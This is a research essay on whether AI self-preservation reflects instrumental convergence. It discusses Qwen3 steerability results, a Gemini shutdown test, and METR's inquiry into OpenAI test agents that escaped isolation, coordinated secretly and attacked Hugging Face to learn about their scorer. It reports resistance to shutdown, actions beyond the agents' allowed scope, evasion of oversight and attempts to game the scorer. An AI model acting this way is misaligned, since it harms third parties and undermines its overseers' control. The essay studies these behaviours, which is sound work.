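In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) measured how much one added instruction could change a model's tendency towards convergent subgoals. He gave versions of the Qwen3 model InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about shutdown, self-copying, hacking, deception and similar matters. One instruction told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be open and to comply with people who override it. Another AI model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed a convergent subgoal.

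| Version of Qwen3 | Told to preserve its ability to act | Told to comply with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Small, trained only to continue text | 66% | 24% |
| Small, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| Large, trained only to continue text | 60% | 25% |
| Large, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |

A fixed preference for survival and resources should have shown up in both columns. But the 82% isn't good evidence of means-end reasoning either, because the instruction came close to asking for the behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which scores versions of the model OLMo-3 saved at different points in training, tells its judge to count only intermediate goals that nobody explicitly requested. Under that rule, many of the responses in the middle column might not count. Hoscilowicz also compared only these two instructions, so the results don't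 show what the models would do without either instruction. He warns that the set is small, the judge is automatic, and differences of a few percentage points mean little, though the gaps in the table are far larger than that.

### Shutdown before and after the task is done

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a cleaner comparison. It re-examined a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model works through maths problems and must submit its answers at the end. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will shut it down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, through 1,000 episodes of each version of the test.

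| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The model failed to comply in the other 93% of episodes, but not always by sabotaging its shutdown. It often tried to save its work or submit early, which also counted as noncompliance. When it didn't comply after the advance instruction, its written reasoning was that it had to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

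In all five versions, shutdown ends the model's ability to act, so a measure of its options would always rank staying on above shutting down. Yet the model's behaviour went from one extreme to the other. The last row is especially informative because the model did nothing to stay on once it had no work left, even though nobody had told it in advance that shutdown took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each.

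These results have limits. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when Google DeepMind tried them, they worked less well than its own. Google DeepMind's prompt produced no failures in 1,000 episodes, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but a different prompt could have a higher one. Gemini also seems to have suspected a trick. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of its failures in the original version, and in 89% of its failures after an advance instruction to comply.

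Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the model's resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. A commenter on the post replies that this is instrumental convergence, because the model resisted on the grounds that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and explicit instructions only outweighed that reason. Another commenter distinguishes this reasoning from a general tendency to preserve oneself whatever the task, and finds no evidence of that tendency here. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what to expect later. The first commenter thinks that training on longer tasks will strengthen such reasoning and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means.

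### Agents that wanted to know how they would be scored

A case from July 2026 was unscripted and involved more capable agents and real targets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into target programs in a specified way, but by mistake the task was impossible for some of them. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts, as The Decoder reported, said they wanted the test's solutions.

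The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
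| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. But in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason (Greenblatt, 2026).

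Access to another company's servers is a textbook example of power, but these agents mostly sought it for a specific purpose. They could already work out the test's answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew the agents' end and the real scoring rules would therefore have seen no need for the attack, and would also have had to know about the agents' mistaken belief to predict it.

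One of the agents coordinating the wider effort hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs. It sent other agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. That is how an agent should treat a means that no longer looks useful, but this agent's record ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of budget instead.

Some of the access had a less definite purpose. Two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and METR found that many had no clear account of how the attack would help but hoped to find something useful and share it. This looks more like the general convergent subgoal of acquiring means now because you don't know what you will need. An agent can do this and still have a specific end, just as Kreps's diner wants a longer menu although she will order only one dish.

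The agents also made trade-offs involving their own survival. Some experiments required an agent to end its run or damage its chances so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its record and couldn't pass, so continuing was worth little. Another agent called off its own experiment minutes before submitting. It put the chance that the experiment would make a difference below 5%, and the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%. Both agents wanted successful submissions, but they differed in what they thought their own runs were still worth. A measure of the individual agent's options would have predicted the second decision but not the first.

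Instructions and ethical concerns influenced the agents only a little. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found one that refused to take part for that reason. One agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner and dropped the idea when another objected. Most agents carried on with the attack, so an explicit statement of scope would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour. In the shutdown test, by contrast, a clear instruction decided the outcome every time.

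OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's evidence comes from those that had joined the message board, so it doesn't show how often agents behave like this. Nobody reran the agents with solvable tasks or a different belief about scoring. And the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

### Four explanations and a way to separate them

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this kind of behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Other explanations are possible, and they differ on what should make the behaviour change.

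| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Whether survival or access would help with the task |
| Imitation of training text | How closely the situation resembles stories and arguments about AI |
| Habits that earned reward in training | Which behaviour training rewarded, even if the present task doesn't call for it |
| Artefacts of the test | Wording, the order of options, and signs that the situation is staged |

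The best evidence for means-end reasoning is that Gemini complied once its task was over, and that some agents gave up their own runs when they thought they couldn't pass. In written scenarios, it is hard to rule out that models are imitating their training text. Qwen3 models trained only to continue text still produced many responses that the judge counted as convergent, so later training with rewards can't be necessary for those responses. The original shutdown result is probably partly an artefact, since the model often suspected a trick.

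Learned habits might explain why the agents in July worked so hard for a passing score on tasks they believed impossible. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and training may have rewarded them for it. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, investigate the agents' motives and how training and deployment produced those motives.

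The explanations can also be true together. A model could learn to reason about means from text and become more persistent through rewards. A good experiment would estimate how much each contributes. Researchers could offer an agent the same extra access under many goals, only some of which it would help with. If the agent took the access 60% of the time when it was useful and 10% of the time when it was useless, usefulness would account for 50 percentage points. Some mix of a general taste for power, habit and imitation would account for the other 10. Repeating the test with unfamiliar wording, and with versions of the model from before and after reward training, would help to separate these three causes.

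Researchers could test a power measure in the same experiment. Among the studies here, only Mazeika and colleagues compared power scores with models' preferences, and their scores were labels given to described outcomes rather than POWER or empowerment. The work that estimates empowerment for language-model agents proposes it as a sign of capability and doesn't compare it with the agents' preferences.

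Google DeepMind's results allow a rough comparison of two rules for predicting whether Gemini will resist shutdown. The first is to always predict resistance, because staying on leaves Gemini more options. Even counting every failure to comply immediately as resistance, this rule is right in 93%, 16%, 0%, 0% and 0% of episodes in the five versions, or 22% on average. The second is to predict resistance only if the task is unfinished and nobody has told the model to allow shutdown. This rule is right 95% of the time. The comparison isn't a fair test, because we know the results and could choose a rule to fit them. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix both rules in advance and try them on new tasks, including some in which the instructions don't mention shutdown.
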